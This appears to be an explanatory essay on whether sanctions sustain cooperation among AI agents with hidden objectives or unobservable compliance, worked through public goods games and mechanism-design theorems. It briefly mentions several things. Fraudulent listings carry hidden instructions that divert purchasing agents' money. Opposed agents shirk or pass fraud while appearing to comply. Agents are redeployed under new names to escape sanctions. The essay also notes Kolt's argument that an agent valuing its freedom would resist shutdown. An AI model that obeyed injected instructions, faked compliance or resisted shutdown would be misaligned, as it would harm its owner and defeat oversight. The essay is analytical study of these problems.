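# Whether sanctions on defectors sustain cooperation among AI agents with private objectives

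## Joint projects, hidden objectives and hidden compliance

A public good is a benefit that reaches every member of a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. Groups tend to provide too little of it, because each member gains by leaving the others to provide it. An old remedy is the sanction, a penalty that someone imposes on a member they believe did not contribute. Economists have studied sanctions mainly in people and firms. The same problem can arise among AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks, such as buying goods or running a web shop, with little human supervision. Agents that work for different owners may know little about each other's objectives and may be unable to tell which of them did their share of a common task.

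Suppose four companies each run a purchasing agent on the same online marketplace. Fraudulent sellers plant hidden instructions in their listings, and an agent that reads one may send its owner's money to the wrong account. The four agents could keep a shared list of bad listings. Maintaining it takes computing time, since some agent has to open each new listing in isolation and examine it, but every agent can read the list whether or not it examined anything. All four owners benefit from the list, but each benefits more if the other three agents do the examining.

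Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "conflict" to mean that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They distinguish this from miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, and from collusion, where agents cooperate but their cooperation is unwanted. They also point out that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. In the marketplace, an agent that leaves the examining to others may be serving its owner faithfully.

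### Two kinds of public good

The usual model of this temptation is the linear public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran with human subjects, four players receive 20 tokens each. All four decide at the same moment how many tokens to put into a common project, and they keep the rest. Giamattei and Llavador (2020), in *Public goods game*, a guide for classroom experiments, describe the same game as one in which the project turns each token into 1.6 tokens and the four players share the result equally. Each token in the project therefore brings every player 0.4 tokens, whoever gave it:

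income = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contribution

Read the tokens as computing time and the project as the list of bad listings. One round then gives these incomes, if every agent contributes either everything or nothing:

| Other agents that give 20 | Income from giving 20 | Income from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping pays 12 more in every row, because an agent's 20 tokens are worth 20 to it if it keeps them and only 20 × 0.4 = 8 if it contributes them. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. But if all four agents keep everything, they earn 20 each, whereas they would earn 32 each if they all contributed everything. People end up close to this prediction. Without any means of punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of Fehr and Gächter's subjects contributed nothing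 in the tenth and last period.

Some projects work only if enough agents join. Suppose the marketplace removes a listing only after three agents have examined it independently. The list is then a threshold public good: everyone receives the benefit if at least three of the four agents take part, and no one does otherwise. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games of this form, in which each player makes a fixed contribution or none. Suppose the benefit is worth 20 to each agent and taking part costs 12. An agent that expects exactly two others to join is pivotal, because its choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. It earns 20 − 12 = 8 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. If all three others join, it earns 8 by joining and 20 by staying out. If fewer than two others join, joining costs it 12 and achieves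 nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Leaving aside randomised strategies, this threshold game has equilibria in which exactly three agents take part and one in which nobody does. Palfrey and Rosenthal prove more generally that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium. A threshold project can therefore succeed without sanctions, which the linear game does not allow, but the agents still have to settle on the good outcome and on which three of them will contribute. Refunding contributions when the project fails does not solve this problem. A refund spares a lone volunteer its loss of 12, but it also adds equilibria in which one agent volunteers and gets its contribution back, and the other three have no reason to change their choices.

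### Sanctions when everything is known

With full information, a large enough penalty solves the problem. *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) considers an authority that charges each player a penalty s for every token it keeps. A kept token is then worth 1 − s to its owner, and a contributed token is worth m, the return to each player (0.4 in the example). Contributing is the better choice when s exceeds 1 − m, and the paper calls a sanction of that size deterrent. In the example, the threshold is 0.6 per token, or 12 for an agent that keeps all 20.

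A penalty of 0.5 is too small to make giving the better choice. If the other three agents give everything, an agent that keeps its tokens has 10 left after the penalty and earns 24 from the project, for a total of 34, compared with 32 if it gives. With a penalty of 0.7, the same agent gets 6 + 24 = 30, so giving is better. Every agent then gives, and nobody pays the penalty. The authority still costs something to run, but universal contribution raises each agent's income from 20 to 32, so the group gains as long as the authority costs each member less than 12.

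In the threshold game, a penalty above 12 on every agent that stays out also makes joining the best choice whatever the others do. But all four agents then join when three would be enough, so the fourth agent's 12 is wasted. An authority with full information could avoid this by naming three agents and threatening only them with the penalty.

All of this assumes that the authority sees exactly what each agent contributed, that it knows what each agent gives up by contributing, and that the penalty takes away something the agents care about. These conditions rarely all hold at once, even among people. Markussen and colleagues remark that sanctions too small to deter a purely selfish person are arguably more common in practice than deterrent ones. One reason they give is that people may find a deterrent penalty unreasonable when the violation could have been an honest error, or when the person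 punished may have complied.

### What an agent wants and what it did

The other agents and an authority may be unable to observe an agent's type or its compliance. Its type is what it privately knows about itself, especially its objectives and what it gives up to take part. Its compliance is whether it did its part. Economists call the first hidden information and the second hidden action. "Objective" here means whatever the agent's choices tend to promote, and implies nothing about feelings.

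An agent's type can be hidden even when its compliance is visible. Suppose the marketplace publishes a log of every examination, with the name of the agent that ran it. Everyone can see that one agent examined nothing last week, but not why. Its computing time may be unusually expensive. It may value the list but prefer that others do the work. Or its owner may take a commission from the fraudulent sellers, which would make it an opposed type, one that prefers the project to fail. The reason matters when setting the penalty, because a penalty of 13 is enough to make an agent whose cost is 12 comply, but not one whose cost is 18.

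In the reverse case, the four companies run identical copies of one model with published instructions on identical hardware, so everyone knows each agent's objective and how much computation the work takes. But the examinations run on private servers, and the only evidence of them is the quality of the list. When a fraudulent listing gets through, knowing the agents' objectives doesn't reveal whether an agent skipped its work or did it and missed the fraud.

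The experiments on people and machines differ in whether compliance is fully visible. Fehr and Gächter showed their subjects what each group member had contributed before letting them punish, so the subjects could see compliance but not the motives of the anonymous strangers in their group. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied learning agents that can only partly observe their partners' actions. These agents decide whether to keep cooperating by looking only at their own past rewards. This works in a large class of games, but Peysakhovich and Lerer also show its limits and argue that an agent needs to understand the intentions behind an action as well as its consequences.

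Hidden compliance may well be common among AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law article on the relation between agents and the people they act for, Kolt (2025) notes that monitoring becomes costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that some of their tasks, such as business decisions for an online shop, are hard to evaluate. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through lack of competence, whereas the classic worry about human agents is disloyalty. An agent may therefore have the right objectives and try to do its part but fail, in which case a sanction only gives it a motive it already had.

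### Games of incomplete information

Game theorists handle hidden types by adding a first move in which a fictitious player called Nature draws the payoffs from a probability distribution. This device, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, turns uncertainty about what others want into uncertainty about a random draw, and it leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) use it in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* to model pairs of AI agents that can ask a human for supervision.

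In the simplest version, each agent sees its own draw but not the others', and all of them know the odds. A strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to every type the agent might turn out to be, such as "take part if the cost is below 7.5". In equilibrium, each agent's rule is the best one available given the others' rules.

The number 7.5 comes from a worked example using the earlier threshold project, which has a benefit of 20 and needs three of four agents to join. Suppose each agent's private cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 15, and an agent expects each of the other three to join with probability one half.

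1. The chance that exactly two of the three others join, so that the agent is pivotal, is 3/8.
2. Joining therefore adds 20 × 3/8 = 7.5 to its expected benefit, and it joins if its cost is below that. This is its cutoff, the highest private cost at which it still takes part.
3. Half of all possible costs lie below 7.5. If every agent uses this cutoff, each one does join with probability one half, and the expectation was correct.

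The project then succeeds in 5 cases out of 16, about 31 percent, although the benefit to each agent exceeds even the highest possible cost. Hidden costs only partly explain the failures. If three agents had agreed always to join, they would keep to the agreement in this example, since each would know that the project would fail if it stayed out. But the agents have no way to choose the three, and an equilibrium in which nobody joins still exists.

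In the linear game, an agent need not guess other agents' types, because keeping its tokens yields 12 more whatever they do. Hidden types are a problem only for whoever sets the penalty. In the threshold game they are also a problem for the agents, since each must estimate its chance of being pivotal. That estimate depends on all agents knowing the same odds, a strong assumption for newly built systems with no track record. Dable-Heath and colleagues observe that even agents that share a human's preferences can conflict if they hold different beliefs about those preferences.

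### What can count as a sanction for an AI agent

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists penalties that a platform or designer could apply to AI agents. The penalties are meant for collusion, but they could also be applied to an agent that shirks.

- Lost reward or score. A learning agent receives a negative reward, which may also cover the recent steps that led up to the offence. For an agent built on a language model, the platform can reject an output and force a new attempt under stricter constraints, or lower a trust score so that the agent wins fewer valuable transactions.
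- Lost access. The platform closes a communication channel, removes shared memory or withdraws the right to call certain tools.
- Exclusion. The platform confines the agent to low-value dealings, suspends it for a fixed time or bars it for good.

Fellow agents can bring about something close to exclusion by refusing to deal with the offender.

These sanctions may not deter AI agents. Kolt observes that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement could deter them, and an agent that is insensitive to reputation will not respond to stigma either. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Designers might try to give agents this self-interest, but Kolt thinks that could backfire, because an agent that cared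 about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that cared about its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) is more hopeful. It analyzes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the same temptation, in which an institution adds graduated penalties to the defector's jail term. It predicts that forward-looking agents, especially AI systems, will avoid conduct that accumulates penalties even if the first penalties are small. But the model already includes the jail term in the agents' payoffs, so the prediction assumes that penalties matter to the agents, which Kolt doubts.

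The objection is strong against fines but much weaker against lost access. A marketplace ban would hinder a purchasing agent whose task is to buy parts at a good price, even if the agent doesn't value freedom. The threat works only if the agent foresees the ban and its task lasts long enough for the ban to interfere, so a suspension that starts tomorrow wouldn't deter an agent that expects to finish within the hour.

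Lost reward works differently again, because it changes the quantity that an agent learns to maximise. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and co-workers on pricing agents that learn by trial and error. The learning rule included a penalty whenever an agent's price rose above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the experimenters raised the penalty. Such a penalty necessarily affects an agent that is still learning, but it does nothing to one that has stopped, unless that agent can anticipate the penalty and has an objective that the penalty would set back.

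A sanction can also fall on the owner, who does care about money and can change the agent's instructions. The player is then the owner and agent together. But Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost and redeploy it under a new name with a clean record. If a new identity costs 2 tokens, a ban of any length cannot cost the owner much more than 2, which is far below the 12 needed in the running example.

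### Sanctions by fellow agents and by an authority

Markussen and colleagues call sanctions formal when a central authority imposes them under a fixed rule, and informal when group members impose them on each other. A formal scheme has a fixed cost even if nobody breaks the rule. Informal sanctions have no fixed cost, but group members must pay for each punishment they impose. A purely self-interested player would never do so in a game that is not repeated indefinitely, but many people do.

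Designers of AI agents can mix the two. In *Normative Modules* (2024), a study of generative agents that learn norms, the agents classify each other's actions as cooperative or not and decide whom to sanction, while the designer fixes the size of the penalty. The sanctions support cooperation only if enough agents classify the same conduct as an offence, so the agents also have to coordinate their classifications. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), Tang, Kong and colleagues leave more to the agents, which learn when to punish one another. The probability of punishment changes over time, and its severity depends on how badly the other agent defected. They report more cooperation than existing methods achieve, and fewer resources used on punishment that has no effect.

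## Sanctions when objectives are hidden but actions are visible

If the marketplace's public log shows which agents took part but not what it cost them, whoever sets the sanction cannot tailor it to each agent. The simplest policy is to announce the same sanction for every agent that stays out and let each one weigh it against its private cost of taking part.

### The cutoff rule

Take a threshold project that gives every agent a benefit b if it succeeds. An agent with private cost c believes the project will succeed with probability P if it stays out. Joining raises that probability by q, the chance that the agent is pivotal. Let S be the sanction it expects if it stays out, and E the sanction it expects by mistake if it joins. Its expected payoffs are:

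- joining: b(P + q) − c − E
- staying out: bP − S

Joining is at least as good when

c ≤ bq + (S − E)

The right-hand side is the agent's cutoff, which equals the benefit times the chance of being pivotal (q) plus the net expected sanction. With a reliable log, E is zero. The term bP cancels because the agent gets that part of the benefit either way. A more valuable project therefore attracts participants only by raising bq. If q is 0.05, doubling the benefit from 1 to 2 raises the cutoff by only 0.05, whereas a sanction raises it one for one.

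Concern for others could also move the cutoff. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1988) solves a game of this kind in which players do not know exactly how altruistic the others are, and reports that existing experiments support the model. In the rule above, an agent that counts the other agents' gains has a larger b, and one that values contributing for its own sake has a smaller c. An observer who sees only the log cannot tell these agents from selfish ones with low costs.

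### Ten agents and a threshold of seven

Now let there be ten agents, of which at least seven must join. Success is worth 1 to everyone, and each agent's cost is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. In a symmetric equilibrium all agents use the same cutoff x, so each of them joins with probability x. An agent is pivotal if exactly six of the other nine join, and the chance of that is

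q = 84x⁶(1 − x)³

where 84 is the number of ways to pick six agents out of nine.

Without sanctions, the cutoff x must equal q, the chance of being pivotal. This holds at x = 0, where nobody joins. At any other cutoff, q/x would have to be 1, but q/x equals 84x⁵(1 − x)³, which peaks at about 0.42. Nobody joining is therefore the only symmetric equilibrium. Suppose agents initially expect each other to join with probability 0.625, where the ratio is highest. The chance of being pivotal is then 0.264, so only agents with costs below 0.264 want to join. Once agents expect this lower cutoff, the chance of being pivotal falls to 0.011, and participation collapses.

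For 80 percent of agents to join, the cutoff must be 0.8. At x = 0.8, an agent's chance of being pivotal is 84 × 0.262 × 0.008 = 0.176, so the net expected sanction must make up the remaining 0.624. The project then succeeds with probability 0.88, the chance that at least seven of ten agents join when each joins with probability 0.8.

This sanction also removes the equilibrium in which nobody joins. An agent with a cost below 0.624 joins whatever it expects the others to do, because the sanction alone outweighs its cost. Such agents make up 62 percent of the group on average. With that many joining, agents with higher costs have a fair chance of being pivotal, so those with costs up to 0.8 join too. No other symmetric cutoff is an equilibrium at this sanction.

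When costs were known, a deterrent penalty never had to be imposed. When they are hidden, an average of two of the ten agents stay out and are penalized. The group loses nothing if the penalty is a fine returned to the group, but it loses about 0.125 per agent if the penalty is a suspension that benefits nobody.

In a larger group, the sanction must provide more of the incentive to cooperate because each agent is less likely to be pivotal. Under any common cutoff, the chance of being pivotal cannot exceed 0.273 with ten agents and a threshold of seven, or 0.087 with a hundred agents and a threshold of seventy. Palfrey and Rosenthal found a related effect in their game with known costs, where the equilibria in which players randomise disappear as the group grows large. McBride (2003) extended their model and found that a small increase in uncertainty about the threshold raises participation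 when the benefit is large and lowers it when the benefit is small.

### Settling who joins by talking

As in the earlier four-agent example, the agents would not need sanctions if they agreed on who always joins. With seven named agents, the project always succeeds, and the total cost averages 3.5, or 0.35 per agent. That leaves each agent 0.65 on average before anyone knows who will be on the list, compared with 0.56 under the sanction of 0.624, or 0.43 if the sanctions are pure waste. A fixed list is therefore better if the agents can agree on one, but somebody has to choose the seven, and the list fails if a listed agent's cost may exceed the benefit.

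*Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) reports an experiment with people in which two of three players had to give up a privately known endowment for all three to benefit. When players moved without communicating, the data strongly supported the equilibrium prediction. Results were mixed when each player could first send a binary message. Players relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic in what they sent.

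*How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Public Goods Games* (2015) comes closer to the ten-agent example, because its players had private costs of contributing. The groups again had three members and needed two contributors. Exchanging two-valued messages or numbers did not significantly improve efficiency, but free text chat did, raising it to the theoretical limit for that form of communication. Language-model agents can also chat freely, so some small groups of them may not need sanctions. But agreement among three people is weak evidence about groups of a hundred, where far more members have something to gain by misreporting.

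### Why large groups fail when everyone must agree

Instead of announcing a sanction in advance, a group could deal with hidden costs by asking each agent what the project is worth to it. The group would go ahead only if the total is high enough, and would use payments to make honesty worthwhile. Economists call the rules for such a procedure a mechanism. Two theorems about mechanisms establish the limits of what the group can achieve with and without force.

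*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision to which all agents must agree. Each agent privately knows what a yes is worth to it, and that value may be negative. If the values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of agents grows. The participation constraint requires that every agent be at least as well off inside the arrangement as outside it, and here it takes the form of a veto.

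The difficulty arises even with two agents. Suppose two companies are considering a joint screening service for new sellers. After an equal split of the bill, the service is worth 3 to a company that buys from many new sellers and −2 to one that buys from a few familiar ones. Each company is equally likely to be either type, and only its own agent knows which. The service should go ahead unless both companies value it at −2, because if only one does, the total is still 3 − 2 = 1.

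When the two reports differ, the agent that reports 3 can compensate the other with a payment t.

1. An agent with value −2 gets t − 2 if the other agent reports 3, and nothing otherwise. It agrees only if t is at least 2.
2. An agent with value 3 expects 3 − t/2 if it is honest. If it claims −2 instead, it expects (3 + t)/2. Lying pays as soon as t exceeds 1.5.

No payment meets both conditions, and more elaborate schedules also fail. An agent with value 3 will be honest only if it expects at least 2.5 more than an agent with value −2, which must expect at least 0. The average must therefore be at least 1.25, but the service yields only 1 per company.

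In a large group the temptation to lie grows, because a single report rarely changes the decision. Suppose agents' values for a project are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the project costs 0.4 per member. With 100 agents, the total value exceeds the cost in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But the group cannot charge an agent that values the project at 0, and any other agent can claim to value it at 0 with little risk of stopping the project. A formula used in *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that under these constraints the group can collect at most about 2.3 on average, against a total cost of 40, so the project can go ahead at most 6 percent of the time. With 10,000 agents, the limit is 0.6 percent. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that going ahead is efficient, yet the probability of doing so still falls toward zero as the group grows.

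The result depends on how the cost grows with the size of the group. Xi and Xie note that Mailath and Postlewaite assume it grows in proportion, and that Hellwig showed in 2003 that the problem fades if the cost is fixed. Xi and Xie put the boundary between the two cases at a cost that grows with the square root of the group's size, because the money a group can collect grows at that rate. A list of fraudulent listings may avoid the problem, since one examination serves any number of readers. The problem remains when every agent must slow down its own purchases to run a check, because each new member adds to the cost.

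### What becomes possible without exit

The second theorem, from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), shows that a group can reach the efficient decision with honest reports and payments that sum to zero, so no outsider has to subsidise it. Earlier schemes made honesty the best choice whatever the others did, but in general their payments did not balance. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme requires honesty to be the best choice only on average, given what an agent believes about the others and provided that they are honest too.

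Their scheme rewards each agent with the total benefit its report is expected to bring the others. The other agents fund this reward in equal shares. An agent that maximises its own value plus this reward is maximising the expected value for the whole group, so it has no reason to lie. Its contribution to the others' rewards does not depend on its own report, so contributing gives it no reason to lie either.

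In the screening example, if an agent reports 3, the service is certain to go ahead, and the other company expects ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5. If the agent reports −2, the service goes ahead only if the other company's value is 3, so that company expects ½ × 3 = 1.5. Each agent pays the other's reward, so when the reports differ, the agent that reports 3 pays the other 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Both agents report honestly, and the service goes ahead exactly when it should. But an agent with value −2 now expects a payoff of −0.5, so it would leave if it could.

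Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the legitimacy of coercion for the financing of public goods*, compares the two theorems and identifies the participation constraint as the difference between them. A sanction on non-participants relaxes this constraint by making refusal less attractive, without revealing or changing anyone's value. With a sanction of 0.5, an agent with value −2 is no worse off inside the scheme than outside it, so it stays. If the payment between the agents rises to 1.5, the highest at which they remain honest, a sanction of 0.25 is enough. Once no type prefers to refuse, the group is in the situation that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume. A sanction too small to achieve this relaxes the constraint only partly.

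The ten-agent example fails for a different reason. Under the sanction of 0.624, the other nine agents reach the threshold with probability 0.738, so even an agent that stays out expects 0.738 − 0.624 = 0.114. That is more than the 0 it gets when nobody joins, so all ten agents would vote for the sanction even after learning their own costs. A veto does not capture an agent's ability to stay out and still benefit from what the others produce.

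In *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, Healy studies this stricter test, in which each agent must prefer paying its share to withholding it while the others still pay theirs. A group can sometimes pass by dividing the cost differently. In one of Healy's examples, two agents split a cost of 40 equally, and the first earns 82 by paying and 84 by withholding. If its share rises from 20 to 30, it earns 72 by paying and 69 by withholding, because production now depends more on its contribution. But a group cannot give every agent the largest share. As Healy's economies grow through replication, the set of outcomes that pass the test shrinks towards the one where nothing is produced. Healy concludes that some form of coercion is necessary, either explicit fines and sanctions or a credible threat to produce nothing if anyone defects.

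Excluding non-payers is a middle course when the good allows it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman 2002) shows that, under certain conditions, substantial provision can survive in a large economy if the provider can keep non-payers from using the good, and that a simple fixed fee is close to the best arrangement. In the ten-agent example, if only participants may read the finished list, full participation is an equilibrium, because an agent that stays out while the others join loses a benefit of 1, which is at least as much as its cost. Nobody joining also remains an equilibrium, because there is then no list from which to exclude anyone.

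### Do the premises hold for AI agents?

Both theorems are about agents with fixed values, and neither was written with software in mind. Three of their premises matter most here.

Independence means that one agent's type carries no information about another's. Agents that run on the same model and hardware probably violate it, at least in their costs. If two copies of one model report computing costs of 0.3 and 0.9 for the same job, one report is suspect. Such correlation can help the group. Xi and Xie cite a result by Kosenok and Severinov that a designer who knows exactly how the agents' values are correlated can combine efficiency, balanced payments and voluntary participation. So Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies less well to near-identical agents than to agents with varied designs. But a project's value to an agent also depends on its owner's business, and copies of one model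 may serve owners in unrelated businesses.

The second premise is that the agents' beliefs about one another are common knowledge. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet need this because their rewards depend on those beliefs. They call their independence condition very restrictive for this reason, and prove a second theorem that relaxes it when the number of types is finite. They also suggest that agents could use preliminary evidence to agree on a class of plausible beliefs. Benchmarks could supply such evidence about computing costs, but they would reveal little about private instructions, which an owner can rewrite at any time.

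Some mechanisms need less knowledge. In *Robust Mechanisms for the Financing of Public Goods*, Brooks and Du (2023) propose one in which agents submit bids, spending on the good rises with the total bid, and each agent pays in proportion to its own bid. If the good is valuable enough to society, this guarantees a minimum level of welfare whatever the agents know and whichever equilibrium they play. An agent that bids nothing pays nothing, so participation can be voluntary, but the guaranteed minimum may be far below the efficient outcome. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) gives a more negative result for a profit-maximising designer who uses a robustness criterion instead of assumed probabilities. With voluntary participation, the probability of provision again approaches zero as the group grows, even where providing the good is always efficient.

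The premise that nobody can opt out looks the weakest for AI agents. An owner can shut an agent down, move it to a competing marketplace, or bring back a copy under a new name. The more the owner would lose by doing any of these, the more a group can rely on force. The loss could be large on a marketplace that handles most of an industry's trade. If there are ten similar marketplaces, the owner may lose almost nothing, which would make participation voluntary again.

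Preventing agents from leaving also gives power to whoever enforces the rule. Bierbrauer asks whether people would accept coercion before they learn their own preferences. They would if the planner is benevolent, since they gain on average, even though they must sometimes pay for a good that they don't value. A self-interested planner also provides the efficient amount but keeps the entire surplus, so people do better with a veto. A veto is also desirable when a profit-maximising firm provides the good. A marketplace operator is such a firm, so agents' owners have reason to want limits on its power to punish. Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* starts from a government that can tax a large population and builds some protection into the mechanism, including the rule that nobody pays if nothing is produced.

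### Agents that want the project to fail

So far, every agent in the ten-agent example has wanted success, and the agents have differed only in cost. Opposed types lose from success. The loss can be small, as for the company with value −2 in the screening example, or large, as for the agent whose owner is working with the fraudulent sellers.

In the cutoff rule, b is negative for an opposed agent, so the chance of being pivotal becomes a reason to stay out. If one agent loses 1 from success and the other nine each join with probability 0.8, its cutoff is 0.624 − 0.176 = 0.448, compared with 0.8 for a supporter. With a cost of 0.4, it joins and expects −1.31, since staying out would give it −1.36. Without the project it would have had 0. The sanction gets the agent to join by making staying out worse, and either choice leaves it worse off than if there were no project.

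Because q is small in large groups, opposition then has little effect on who joins. With a hundred agents and a threshold of seventy, a loss of 1 lowers an agent's cutoff by at most 0.087. Under a veto, opposition has a large effect. *Lexicographic Robustness* describes a firm that wants to build a plant that any resident can block. Only the residents themselves know how much damage the plant would do to them. Every resident then has to be compensated, and each can gain by exaggerating the damage. Removing the veto would get the plant built, but it would harm the residents whose damage is real.

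A uniform sanction can also make agents complete a project that leaves the group worse off. Suppose six of the ten agents lose 1 from success and four gain 1. Success then lowers the group's total payoff by 2, before counting what the agents give up by taking part. Yet a sanction of 2 is enough to make all ten join, whatever they expect the others to do, and the public log looks the same as it would with unanimous support. The scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoids this because the agents report their values first and the group cancels a project that does more harm than good. A group that suspects opposition would do well to find out how widespread it is before punishing anyone for staying out.

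Some opposed agents won't join under any available sanction. If the owner colluding with the sellers loses 3 when the list succeeds, and its agent's cost is 0.5, the sanction must exceed 0.5 + 3 × 0.176 = 1.03 to make the agent join. If the marketplace's harshest penalty is a ban, from which this owner would lose 0.9, the agent stays out. An agent that joins under threat can still examine listings carelessly or pass the fraudulent ones, since the log records only that it took part.

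## Sanctions when compliance cannot be observed

If the marketplace stops publishing its log, whoever sets the sanction has only indirect evidence of which agents did their share, such as the fraud they missed. Any rule based on that evidence will punish some agents that did their share and spare some that did not.

### The net expected sanction

Let p be the chance that an agent that stays out receives a sanction, q the chance that an agent that takes part receives one by mistake, and s the size of the sanction. (In the cutoff rule above, q was the chance of being pivotal. From here on, π stands for that chance.) An agent expects to lose ps if it stays out and qs if it takes part, so the net expected sanction is

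ps − qs = (p − q)s

and the agent takes part when c ≤ bπ + (p − q)s.

If the evidence does not distinguish participants from non-participants, p equals q and the size of the sanction has no effect on participation under the rule. If q exceeds p, a larger sanction reduces participation. This could happen if the marketplace punished agents for wrongly clearing fraudulent listings, because an agent that examined no listings would clear none and so avoid punishment.

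In the ten-agent example, the group needs a net expected sanction of 0.624 for 80 percent of agents to join. The sanction itself must then be 0.624/(p − q), which grows quickly as the evidence gets worse:

| p | q | Sanction needed | Participant's expected loss | Agents that would rather leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.08 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.21 | those with costs above 0.71 |
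| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.56 | 0.47 | those with costs above 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 6.24 | 2.81 | all |

The last column assumes that leaving is worth 0 and that the other nine agents stay and keep to the cutoff of 0.8. A participant then benefits from a success with probability 0.914, so its expected payoff is 0.914 − qs − c. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, mistaken sanctions reduce that payoff by 0.08. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, they reduce it by 2.8, which is more than the agent can gain from the project, so even an agent that could examine listings for free would leave if it could. Between these two cases, the agents with the highest costs leave first.

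If p is the probability of a sanction for staying out and q the probability for taking part, a participant's expected loss is 0.624/(p/q − 1), which depends only on the ratio p/q. No agent wants to leave if this ratio is at least 6.5, and all of them do if it is below 1.7. A stricter standard of proof can therefore help even though it lets more offenders escape. For example, if it lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5 and q from 0.1 to 0.01, the sanction must rise from 0.78 to 1.27, but a participant's expected loss falls from 0.08 to 0.01.

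In this calculation, a rare heavy sanction is equivalent to a frequent light one, but people may not see it that way. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe report a laboratory game with uncertain evidence in which potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction.

If the sanction is a fine rather than a ban, sharing the proceeds among the other nine agents can keep agents from leaving. In the bottom row of the table, a participant then pays 2.81 on average and receives 2.93. But a single mistaken fine is still 6.24, six times the value of success, and some agents could not pay it. Sharing the fines also gives each agent a reason to accuse the others.

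Hidden types make the evidence harder to use, because an agent's q depends on how good it is at the work. An honest but weak examiner might miss so much fraud that its chance of a sanction is 0.7 when it takes part and 0.9 when it does not. With a sanction of 0.78, its net expected sanction is 0.16 instead of 0.62, so it has little reason to take part, and it still loses 0.55 on average when it does.

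### Penalties on the whole group

A group can avoid judging individuals by basing rewards and penalties on the joint result. Moral hazard is economists' term for the temptation to shirk when nobody can observe effort. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the classic analysis of this problem in groups, shows that if a team can observe only its total output and divides all of it among its members, no way of dividing it makes everyone work as hard as would be efficient. Border (2004) gives a full proof in a set of lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*.

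When compliance cannot be observed, nobody knows whom to penalise. At the efficient level of effort, the last unit of work costs an agent about as much as it produces, say 1 token. An agent that skips it saves 1 token, so its pay must fall by at least 1 to deter it. But if any of four agents could have skipped the work, the pay of all four must fall by 1. Total pay would then fall by 4 tokens while output falls by only 1, which is impossible in a team that always divides its whole output.

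The problem disappears if the team can commit to giving up its output whenever it falls short of a target. Suppose full effort by the four agents produces 80 tokens and costs each agent 12. Each receives 15 if output reaches 80 and nothing otherwise. An agent that shirks saves at most 12 and loses 15, so working is its best choice as long as the others work. An outsider has to hold the tokens, because after a shortfall the four agents would all rather divide what they produced than give it up.

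This scheme assumes that the outsider can measure output exactly and knows each agent's cost well enough to promise a payment above it, and that agents care only about their average payoff. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the scheme does not generally work for agents that dislike risk. The paper also analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when the outcome is low. This contract achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that keeps the money inside the team.

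Group penalties cause larger losses when types are hidden. In the ten-agent example, suppose every agent loses g whenever the project fails. Joining now helps avoid the penalty as well as secure the benefit of 1, so the cutoff is (1 + g)π. For a cutoff of 0.8, g must be 3.54. The project still fails 12 percent of the time, because four or more agents sometimes have costs above the cutoff, so the average agent loses 0.43 to the penalty, compared with 0.20 under individual sanctions with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Under the group penalty, agents with costs above 0.61 would rather leave. The equilibrium in which nobody joins, which individual sanctions removed, also remains, because no agent can prevent the failure alone.

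An opposed agent that cannot be penalized, perhaps because it is about to reappear under a new name, can also use the scheme against the others by doing nothing. This makes failure more likely, and the other nine agents are penalized if it happens.

A group penalty that makes everyone work does not ensure that they work on the right thing. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) illustrates this with professional cycling, where riders know things about their own form that their team does not. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that management had the team support an unwell contender for the overall title on a day when Cavendish himself was strong.

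### Temporary breakdowns of cooperation

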